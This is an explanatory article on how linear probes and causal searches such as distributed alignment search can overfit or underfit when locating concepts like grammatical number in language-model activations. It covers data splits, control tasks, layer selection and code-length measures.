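# Overfitting and Underfitting in Probes and Causal Searches for Concepts inside Neural Networks

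## What probes and causal searches do, and how they can fit a concept badly

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps, and the numbers it computes along the way have no labels. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, and two of their common tools involve training. A probe is a model, usually a small one, that they train to predict a concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a noun is singular or plural, from the network's internal states. A causal search learns which part of an internal state to replace so that the network's output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Both tools have parameters fitted to examples, so both can overfit by following the examples too closely or underfit by missing a real pattern. In most of machine learning a bad fit gives poor predictions, but here it gives a false claim about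 the network, such as that a certain layer tracks grammatical number when it doesn't.

### Reading a concept and replacing it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position, it computes a vector called an activation, which has 1,024 numbers in Pythia-410M, a small open model. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of methods for finding concepts in language models, uses pairs of sentence openings such as "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are". The two differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The model predicts the verb at "senators", so if it gets both verbs right, information about the subject must have reached that position by the last layer. The activation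 at "senators" in one of the middle layers is therefore a reasonable place to look for the concept of grammatical number.

To train a probe there, a researcher runs a few hundred such openings through the model, records the activation h at the last word of each, and labels it singular or plural. The model stays frozen, meaning that only the probe's parameters change during training. A linear probe computes w · h + c, where the vector w and the constant c are its parameters, and predicts "plural" when the result is above zero. CausalGym provides 400 training examples and 100 separate test examples for each task. Researchers usually conclude from a good result that the activation contains the number of the subject, and from a bad one that it lacks this information or holds it in an unusable form. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov documents both interpretations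 in the literature and questions how far the scores support them.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, changes the computation instead of reading it. The researcher first runs the model on a source input, here "The authors near the senators", and stores the activation at "senators". The researcher then runs the model on the base input, "The author near the senators", replaces all or part of the activation at the same layer and position with the stored values, and lets the later layers run. If the model now continues with "are", the copied values were enough to change the verb.

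Whole-state patching copies the entire activation at the chosen site and learns nothing. It shows whether the site matters and leaves open which part of the activation did the work. To narrow this down, one can copy only the component along a single direction a, a vector of length one:

h′ = h_base + (a · h_source − a · h_base) a

Suppose the base activation has the value −2 along a and the source activation has +3. The intervention then adds 5a to the base activation and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged.

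The direction can come from a probe, with w scaled to length one. It can also come from distributed alignment search (DAS). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which learns the direction from its effect on the output. The network stays frozen while gradient descent adjusts the direction until the patched run on "The author near the senators" gives "are". DAS can also learn several directions together, which form a linear subspace. In its general form, it learns a rotation of the activation, exchanges some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. The rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses activations so that separate parts stand for separate variables of an algorithm.

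The usual score for such experiments is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of input pairs on which the patched output matches what the hypothesised algorithm predicts. For the senators, the algorithm might be "store the number of the subject, then choose a matching verb". If the patched model gives the predicted verb on 93 of 100 pairs, IIA is 0.93. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy when base and source are the same input. Pairs for which the algorithm predicts no change of verb are not much harder to get right, since they mostly test that patching doesn't damage the model's output.

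### Encoded and used

An activation encodes a piece of information if a probe can recover that information from it. The network uses the information if changing it changes the output in the way the concept predicts. A probe can recover information that the network doesn't use, because the probe's training doesn't take into account what the network does next.

Belinkov compares two results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained a probe for subject–verb number on a language model, used the probe's gradients to adjust the model's activations, and found that the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out what each one found. Removing a property that probes scored highly on did not always hurt the model's performance much. So only some probes find information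 that the network uses, and their scores alone are not enough to identify them. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a clear case of a probe finding information that the model did not use. On trials where a language model had answered wrongly, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance.

A single probe can rely both on features that strongly affect a model's answer and on features that affect it less. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a linear truth probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer deceptively. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that expresses an activation as a sum of many fixed directions, or features, with few of them active at once. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, then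 by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed, while removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent. When the team ranked the features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the rates were 12 and 8.5 percent, so the direction of the difference seems more reliable than its size.

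Tests of whether a network uses a concept can mislead too. A common one deletes the probe's direction from the activation and checks whether the network's accuracy drops. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an example with two numbers. Suppose the activation holds the concept y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second number, and the network's output suffers only if its later layers rely on the first. In the networks Jiang tested, a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case, so neither a large drop in the network's accuracy nor the lack of one showed whether the network needed the concept. Jiang then removed directions until no linear probe beat chance, and found that two pretrained models depended on information that had looked unused for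 most of their performance. Their accuracy fell by 71 and 89 percent in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 3 percent.

### Why a held-out test does not settle the matter

The standard check for a bad fit compares the error on the training examples with the error on held-out examples, which were not used in the fitting. A small training error with a large held-out error indicates overfitting, and a large error on both indicates underfitting.

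Probes are prone to overfitting because activations have so many dimensions. With 1,024 numbers per activation and 400 examples, a linear probe can fit any labelling of the examples, even a random one, as long as the activations are linearly independent. Its training accuracy is then no evidence that it has found the concept. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify this high dimensionality as a source of spurious correlations. They recommend validating probes on data that differ from the training data, and using probes only to generate hypotheses that are then tested with interventions.

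Held-out examples expose a probe that has only stored its training set, but they measure how well the probe predicts, while the researcher wants to learn about the network. For example, the words "The authors near the senators" already determine whether the subject is singular or plural. A capable enough classifier could work this out from the raw text, without a language model, and score perfectly on new sentences. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the general point that the complete input constrains every later activation, so an activation contains no new knowledge, and the question is how the network represents, organises and perhaps uses what the input already held. A probe that does the organising itself will pass the held-out test. So will a probe that follows some other property of the sentences, if the held-out sentences share it, as they usually do when they come from the same templates.

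A low held-out score is also ambiguous. The network may lack the concept, or it may have the concept in a form the probe could not express.

### The kinds of bad fit

The table lists the distinct failures, with the number of the subject as the concept throughout.

| Direction of the error | Failure | Example | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much | Memorising the sample | The probe stores which of its 400 training sentences have the label "plural" | The concept is present in an activation that lacks it |
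| Too much | Learning the task | The activation holds only the words of the sentence, and a large probe works out which noun is the subject | The network has already computed the concept at this layer |
| Too much | Fitting a correlated feature | The probe follows the second noun, whose number is always the opposite of the subject's in the training sentences | The concept sits in a direction that carries something else |
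| Too much | Producing an effect the network itself does not produce | Patching turns "is" into "are" through a route that is idle in normal runs | The network uses the concept at this place |
| Too little | Probe or map too weak | The number is a non-linear function of the activation, and the probe is linear | The concept is absent |
| Too little | Subspace too small | The number takes up three dimensions, and the search replaces one | The network uses the concept only in part, or follows another algorithm |
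| Too little | Too little training or data | The search stops before it has found the right direction | The concept is absent or unused |

When a probe or causal search learns the task itself, the error is hard to see because the score reflects a real computation, but one done by the probe or search rather than the network. Researchers gauge this risk in probes with control tasks, whose arbitrary labels a probe can solve only by memorising. For causal searches, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random parameters. The task was to say, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and these untrained networks performed at chance. IIA also stayed at chance in small networks, but it rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They read the result as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out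 of random structure. The small networks support that reading, but in the very wide ones DAS raised IIA even though the networks had learned nothing.

The correlated feature in the table is a real risk in the senators example. CausalGym is based on an older test suite, SyntaxGym, whose grammatical sentences for this task include "The author near the senators is good" and "The authors near the senator are good". In those two sentences, the second noun has the opposite number from the subject, so it reveals the subject's number. Arora and colleagues removed this clue by keeping the second noun the same within each pair of sentences.

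A subtler case occurred in a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". In the ninth layer, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent the relation "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 1.00. Geiger and colleagues then searched within that subspace and found a part that represented the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 0.98. They concluded that, despite the perfect score for the relation, the layer stored the identities of the two words, and the apparent relation was a by-product of storing both.

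An intervention can also succeed through a mechanism that the network doesn't ordinarily use. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that replacing part of an activation could change the output as if a feature had changed, even though the effect ran through a dormant parallel pathway. Sharkey and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues contest these findings. There is less doubt that a search can create effects, since Arora and colleagues confirmed earlier evidence that DAS can make a model produce arbitrary input-output mappings.

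A map that is too weak underfits and can lead to a false negative, as in a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. The network computes "p and q", but its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both. Suppose a researcher assumes that the first unit stores p and copies its value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). The algorithm predicts "true", since both p and q are now 1. The network outputs −0.26, which means "false" because it is below the threshold of zero. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network does not handle p and q as separate variables. If the researcher undoes the rotation before the exchange, every exchange comes out as the algorithm predicts, because the network does store the two variables separately, but in a basis that a unit-by-unit search cannot reach.

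The size of the subspace matters in the same way. In a trained network with 16 units per layer, on the task with the two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues measured an IIA of 0.88 in the first layer with an intervention of size 1, 0.97 with size 2 and 1.00 with size 8. Someone who had stopped at size 1 would have reported that the algorithm describes the network only roughly. But these are scores on the training pairs, and a larger subspace makes it easier for the search to overfit, so the rise alone does not prove that the concept needed the extra dimensions.

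Scarce data can lead to either overfitting or underfitting. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for finding the parts of a network that cause its behaviour. It warns that supervised searches, like all parametric methods (methods with adjustable numbers fitted to data), can overfit or underfit, and that this can be a key concern when data are scarce. The version published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026 keeps the general warning. With twenty sentence pairs, a flexible search can easily find a direction that changes the verb in all twenty but fails on the next pair. A search restricted enough to avoid this may find no direction at all, even in a model that gets every verb right.

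## Splitting the data so that memorisation shows

A linear probe can fit even random labels when the activations have more dimensions than there are training examples, because getting the sign of w · h right for n examples puts only n conditions on the d weights in w. Held-out examples expose this memorising only if they differ from the training examples in whatever the probe could have memorised. A new sentence about a word that appeared in training may not be different enough, because the probe could have memorised that word's label.

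### How many random labellings a linear probe can fit

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 also covers the case of more examples than dimensions. Take n points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent, and label each point by a fair coin toss. The probability that a hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes is

P(n, d) = 2^(1−n) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

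where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m, and zero if k is larger than m.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one point at a time. Let S(n, d) be the number of separable labellings of n points. Each of these labellings can be extended to a new point in at least one way. Both ways work if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift can then put the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for S(n, d−1) of the old labellings, and S(n+1, d) = S(n, d) + S(n, d−1). Starting from S(1, d) = 2, the recursion gives twice the sum in the brackets, and dividing by all 2^n labellings gives the formula. For four points in a plane, 8 of the 16 labellings are separable.

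The count does not depend on where the points lie, as long as they are in general position. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (1967), credit this result to the nineteenth-century mathematician Schläfli. For a probe, the result means the formula holds whatever the network has computed.

Activations in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open language model, have 4,096 dimensions. With n = 2,000 examples, the sum includes every non-zero term and equals 2^1999, so the probability is exactly 1. With n = 8,192, it includes the lower half of a symmetric row of 8,192 terms and equals 2^8190, so the probability is one half. The probability drops sharply around that point, from about 98 percent at 8,000 examples to about 1 percent at 8,400, according to a normal approximation. The constant c in a probe acts like one extra dimension and makes almost no difference.

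Real activations can violate general position, for instance when two inputs produce the same vector. Even so, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in their work on *RAPTOR*, a method for fitting linear probes, that a hyperplane can often separate labelled activations almost perfectly. Those labels were real, so some of the probes may have found the concept, but we can't tell from the training score which ones did.

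### How many examples and how much regularisation

A probe that is able to memorise its training data may still generalise. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three concepts on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The probes read the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT, which have thousands of dimensions, so with this few examples they could easily have fitted random labels. They still worked on conversations from other sources, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

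The number of training examples needed varied by concept. Checkervarty counted a learning curve as saturated once no further doubling of the data raised AUROC by more than 0.01. Probes for high-stakes situations reached that point at 110 to 170 examples, while probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed at least 350, and two of their four curves were still rising at 590. Learning a single kind of conversation took about the same number of examples for every concept, with a median of 7 to 11 examples of that kind giving half of the possible gain. The concepts differed in how much training on some kinds of conversation helped with others. For high-stakes situations, a training set without the kind being tested still gave 95 percent of the gain, compared with two thirds for instruction following. A researcher probing for a varied concept therefore needs examples of each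 variety.

A probe trained on too few examples can also miss a concept that is present. In *Before the Choice*, a probe on activations with 5,376 dimensions was tested on its ability to find specified content in families of examples it had not seen. It scored 0.394 when trained on about 218 cases, 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. Someone who had stopped at 218 might have concluded that the activations held little of this content. Refitting the probe on growing portions of the training data guards against this mistake, because a low held-out score is only weak evidence that a concept is absent if the score is still rising as data is added.

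Regularisation limits how closely the probe fits its training examples. The usual linear probe, logistic regression, minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w · h + c))), with y = 1 for one class and −1 for the other. If w and c separate the training set perfectly, scaling them up together always reduces this loss. For example, doubling w and c reduces the loss on an example with y(w · h + c) = 2 from 0.127 to 0.018. So no finite w is best, and the result depends on when training stops. A ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, restores a finite solution. If λ is too small, the probe fits chance patterns in the sample, and if it is too large, the probe underfits.

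Gao and colleagues chose λ separately for each model, layer and concept, using validation data kept apart from the training and test examples. Across six models and six datasets, test accuracy averaged over layers was 3.5 percentage points higher than with a fixed penalty. The direction w was also more stable. When the team repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the data and refitted, the median cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90, against 0.81 with the fixed penalty. Stability matters when a researcher plans to intervene along w, because a direction that depends on the sample is a poor candidate for one the network uses. To rescale the activations, the team used means and standard deviations computed from the training examples alone, because using all the data would leak information from the test set into training.

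### What training and test examples must not share

Regularisation does not help if the test set contains near-copies of training examples, because a probe that memorises the training set will still pass the test. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes to assign the tokens in Pythia-160M's vocabulary to 35 categories, using the row of numbers the model stores for each token. The vocabulary contains variants of the same word, such as "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space before it. Under a random split, 37 percent of the positive test tokens had a variant in the training set, and the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.874. It fell to 0.841 when all variants of a word had to stay on the same side of the split.

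That small drop in the median hides one category that fell to 0.500, the level of guessing, at every stage of the model's training. The probe had learned nothing general about that category, and its above-chance score under the random split had come entirely from variants of training words. Most other categories still scored well above chance.

In ordinary text the overlap can be much larger. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing. In this task, a probe uses activations to predict a grammatical or semantic label for a word or phrase, or for a pair of them. They counted the test items that also occur in the training data with only one label, which a probe can solve by remembering that label. These items made up 98 percent of the test set in the OntoNotes part-of-speech data, 90 percent in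 the English Web Treebank, and only 3 percent in a dataset on relations between two nouns.

They then removed these items and tested the same probes again. On the English Web Treebank, a linear probe on the language model BERT fell from about 94 to 80 percent. A linear probe on a copy of BERT with random weights fell from about 63 to 26 percent, which means that much of the copy's apparent knowledge of grammar had been memory for words. The removal leaves mostly ambiguous and rare words, which makes the test harder and may explain some of BERT's loss, but it would not explain why the random network lost so much more. On 11 of the 17 datasets, the random networks lost more than the trained ones.

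Repeated names cause the same problem. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of how to detect language models' false answers, used a dataset with several questions about each scientist. On a Llama model, a small neural network used as a probe had an AUROC of 0.904 when questions were split at random and 0.765 when all questions about a person stayed together. On a Mistral model, the figures were 0.867 and 0.681. The grouped test also used cross-validation instead of a single test set, so the shared names may not account for the entire gap. Another detection method's AUROC fell by only 0.009 and 0.022 on the same questions, which suggests that the risk of inflated scores depends on the probe as well as the data. Researchers can take the same precaution in causal searches by fitting an alignment map on one set of names and testing it on another.

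When near-copies carry opposite labels, leakage can push the score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) probed a model on pairs of nearly identical inputs, where the supplied text conflicted with the model's memory in only one input of each pair. A random split often put one input in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe tended to give the test input its partner's label, which was always wrong, and scored 0.244 at one layer. Keeping both inputs on the same side of the split raised the score to 0.56.

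*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects two probes from its own earlier version that had leaks of this kind. The first compared two replies, and its data had two rows for each pair, +Δ and −Δ, with opposite labels. If w · Δ is positive, then w · (−Δ) is negative, so a probe of this kind that has fitted one row automatically gets the other right. This probe had scored 84.5 percent before the correction. The second judged single replies, and 74 percent of its test replies had their partner in the training set. It scored 21.75 percent, and rose above chance once both replies in each pair were kept on the same side of the split. The correction includes a check that counts how many of the units from which the rows were made appear on both sides of the split. The count should be zero. A unit can be a pair of replies, as here, or a source document cut into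 passages.

A grouped split can also show that a probe's high score does not come from memorisation. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect corrupted solutions to problems, first with variants of the same problem in both the training and test sets, and then with all variants of each problem in only one of the two. AUROC changed by at most 0.003 in five models, so shared problems and templates did not explain the high scores.

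A strict split reduces the amount of usable data. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) trained classifiers to decide whether one word names a category that includes another, as "animal" includes "cat". Restricting each word to one part of the data reduced the dataset from 70,679 pairs to 28,295, because pairs that mixed words from different parts had to be dropped. Splitting by both word and template also loses data. If every word appears in eight templates, holding out a fifth of the words and two of the templates leaves 60 percent of the rows for training and 5 percent for testing, and the other 35 percent are unusable.

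### Probes that fit perfectly and fail on new words

Splitting by word can change the conclusions about hundreds of probes at once. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. Nadaf trained 1,272 probes across six models to predict the answers to 12 tasks, such as giving the plural of a word or the capital of a country. Each probe had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Every input appeared in eight templates, and Nadaf kept all eight versions on the same side of an 80/20 split.

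A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top ten. On their training data, 591 probes reached at least 95 percent accuracy. Of these, 165 generalised, scoring at least 50 percent on new inputs, and 426 fell below 10 percent. If the rows had been split at random, most test words would also have appeared in the training set, in other templates, and many of the 426 might have looked successful. Nadaf also trained matching probes on shuffled labels to measure selectivity.

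The collapse shows that those probes memorised, but the models may still have held the answers. For plurals in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the best of the trained probes scored zero on new words. But when Nadaf applied the model's own output layer directly to its activations, the right answer was among the top ten tokens in 80 percent of cases at the best layer. The probe probably failed because nearly every word has its own plural, so the answers for the held-out words never appeared as labels in training. Splitting by word suits concepts with a few labels that recur across words, such as singular and plural, better than tasks in which every word has its own answer.

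### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer or token position holds a concept, so they train a probe at each and look for the best. If they compare the probes on the test set, the highest score is partly luck. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains the concept, and the test set has 100 examples, 50 from each of two classes. Each probe is expected to score 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores are independent, the best of the 32 will score about 60 percent on average, and there is about a 60 percent chance that at least one probe scores 60 or higher. Searching five token positions at each layer raises the expected best score to about 63 percent.

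With 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points and the best of 32 layers averages about 53 percent. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so their scores rise and fall together and the real inflation is smaller than in this example. Reporting the best of several training runs with different random seeds also inflates the score by chance, while reporting their average does not. Ray Choudhury and Kalra kept the best of three runs, but their runs differed from the average by no more than 0.1 percent, so this had little effect on their results.

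The remedy is to make every choice on validation data and use the test set once, at the end. In the example, the layer that scored 60 percent on validation data should score about 50 on the test set. Gao and colleagues used about 64 percent of the examples for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, and reported the test accuracy of the layer that did best in validation. With less data, cross-validation removes the need for a fixed validation set. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would solve a problem. They divided the training data into five parts, validated on each in turn, and chose the layer, token position and regularisation strength together from the results, without using the test problems.

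Nadaf used only training and test sets, and reported whichever of 16 or 21 layers had the highest test score. Some test sets had about 80 rows, made by putting 10 words into eight templates. Rows that share a word are not independent, so the uncertainty is closer to that of 10 examples than of 80. The score of 91 percent for naming the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-9B is too high to be explained by picking the best layer. The score of 11.8 percent for capitals in a Mistral model is just above the study's threshold of 10 percent, and could easily be due to picking a layer that scored well by chance.

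The validation data need the same grouping as the test data. In the hypernymy study, using a validation set that shared words with the training set led to settings under which the classifier memorised words and did worse on new words. A leaky validation score can also rank layers badly. With the probe that scored 0.244 on split pairs, it would penalise the layers at which the probe recognised the pairs best. If a researcher tries another layer after seeing a disappointing test score, the test set has become validation data, and an unbiased final score requires new examples.

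## Choosing how powerful the probe may be

A strict split reveals when a probe has memorised its training examples, but not when it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay by John Hewitt, illustrates the problem with a camera. A neural network can learn to recognise the objects in a camera's pictures, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to recognise them. Similarly, if an activation preserves the whole input, a large enough probe with enough training data can extract anything that the input determines.

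The usual precaution is a weak probe, most often a linear one. Alain and Bengio, who brought linear probes to image networks, argued that a classification network has to make its final activation readable by a linear classifier. This argument is strongest for the last layer. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) cites the objection that most networks are not trained to make information linearly separable, so a linear probe can miss a concept that the network represents in another form. A more powerful probe therefore lowers the risk of a false negative but raises the risk of a false positive. The same trade-off applies to alignment maps in causal searches.

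### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". They built the control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. For each word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data.
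3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in the training and test sentences alike, whatever its role in the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

Suppose the random draw labels "senators" a past-tense verb. No language model could have learned this in advance, so the probe can get it right only by identifying the word from the activation and memorising its label. The probe has to guess the labels of words that never occur in training, which limits its accuracy. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Arora and colleagues later applied the same idea to DAS.

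Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences, using the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The table gives their results in percent.

| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
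| One hidden layer | 1,000 units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy on them by another 21.6 points, but on the real tags by only 0.1. That small gain could easily come from the probe's extra capacity, so we can infer little from it about ELMo.

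Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, but it did not make these probes more selective. They became more selective when they had far fewer hidden units, were trained on fewer sentences, or were penalised by the right amount for large weights. Narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy isn't enough, because the same words recur in the test sentences with the same random labels, so a probe that has memorised those labels shows little gap.

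The more powerful probes also made different mistakes from the linear ones. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the hidden-layer probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often correctly tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combined them. If so, it computed some of its distinctions itself instead of reading them from the network's representation.

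Restricting the probe can reduce its accuracy on harder tasks. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, as "authors" depends on the verb in "The authors write". For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules, which attached every occurrence of that word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single weight matrix, reached 89.0 percent on the real task and 82.4 on the control. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3 and 93.0, so its selectivity was −0.7. Its extra 3.3 points on the real task may reflect information about syntax that the bilinear probe could not extract, or its greater capacity to learn the task.

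Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). The first layer is closer to the input, so the probe may have been more accurate there because it could identify the words more easily. Hewitt writes that this leaves open which layer represents parts of speech better.

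Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised a task like the real one from the same activations, but not that it did memorise the real one. In the ELMo experiment, the probe with 1,000 hidden units had a selectivity of 4.5, but the linear probe's score shows that it could extract nearly all the same information.

### Measuring effort by code length

Selectivity compares final accuracies, but two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. They imagine a sender who knows the activations and their labels, and who wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who knows only the activations. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability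 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.87 takes about 0.2.

The receiver does not have the trained probe at the start, so the total has to include the cost of obtaining it. The online code does this by training the probe during the transmission. The sender divides the n labels into blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. The first block goes out without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain it on everything sent up to that point. The total length is

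L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | x_{t_i+1}, …, x_{t_{i+1}})

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, x and y are the activations and labels, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

Suppose two probes for grammatical number, on two different layers, both reach 95 percent accuracy on held-out sentences after training on 800 examples. They could still produce these costs:

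| Labels sent | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total bits | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.4 | 160 |
| All | | 250 | | 490 |

Without a probe, sending the 800 labels would take 800 bits. After 100 examples, the probe on layer A has nearly learned the rule, while the one on layer B still does little better than guessing. If each fully trained probe would need 0.2 bits per label, or 160 bits for all 800, the remaining 90 bits for layer A and 330 bits for layer B are due to the probes having to learn the rule. Voita and Titov interpret this remainder as a measure of the probe's size, even though the online code never transmits the probe's weights.

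Their other method, the variational code, does charge for the weights. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and adds the cost of describing these distributions to the cost of the labels:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)]

Here α is the distribution over the weights θ that both sides agreed on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far β is from α. A weight that needs little precision takes few bits to send. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists these two codes as the standard ways to compute description lengths for neural networks.

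Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe of two hidden layers. At ELMo's input layer, where the vectors do not yet depend on context, the probe scored 93.7 percent on the real tags and 96.3 percent on the random ones, which misleadingly suggested that the layer encoded random labels better than grammar. The online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, and code length never did. The variational method also removed units that the probe did not need. For the real tags, 33 and 49 of the original 1,000 units remained in the two hidden layers, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags.

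For the real tags, the online code was shorter on ELMo's first contextual layer (96 kilobits) than on its second (115 kilobits), although selectivity was higher on the second. Selectivity subtracts the control score, but this code length does not. If we subtract the real code length from the control code length, the difference is also larger on the second layer, at 602 kilobits compared with 419 on the first.

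Code lengths are comparable only on the same data. In the worked example, if both probes need 0.2 bits per label from the 801st example on, the difference stays at 240 bits while the ratio of the two totals approaches one as examples are added. The length of the variational code also depends on α. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out that a researcher can choose α to favour particular probes. The online code avoids this choice, but its length still depends on the probe's architecture, the training method and the division into blocks.

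### Comparing probes of every complexity

Code length combines accuracy and complexity in one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues instead measure them separately, training many probes of different complexity on the same activations. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a curve, the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. The area under this curve, over a fixed range of complexity, is a summary score called the Pareto hypervolume.

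The result depends on how one measures complexity. For linear probes, the team used the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could learn. Unlike a control task, this method gives each occurrence of a word its own random label and scores the probe on the training set, so it measures only the capacity to memorise.

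"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" compared BERT's activations with two representations that ignore context, fastText word vectors and a one-hot code that records only the word's identity. For part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. If we counted only the information that a simple probe can read, we would have to conclude that a list of words encodes more grammar than BERT does.

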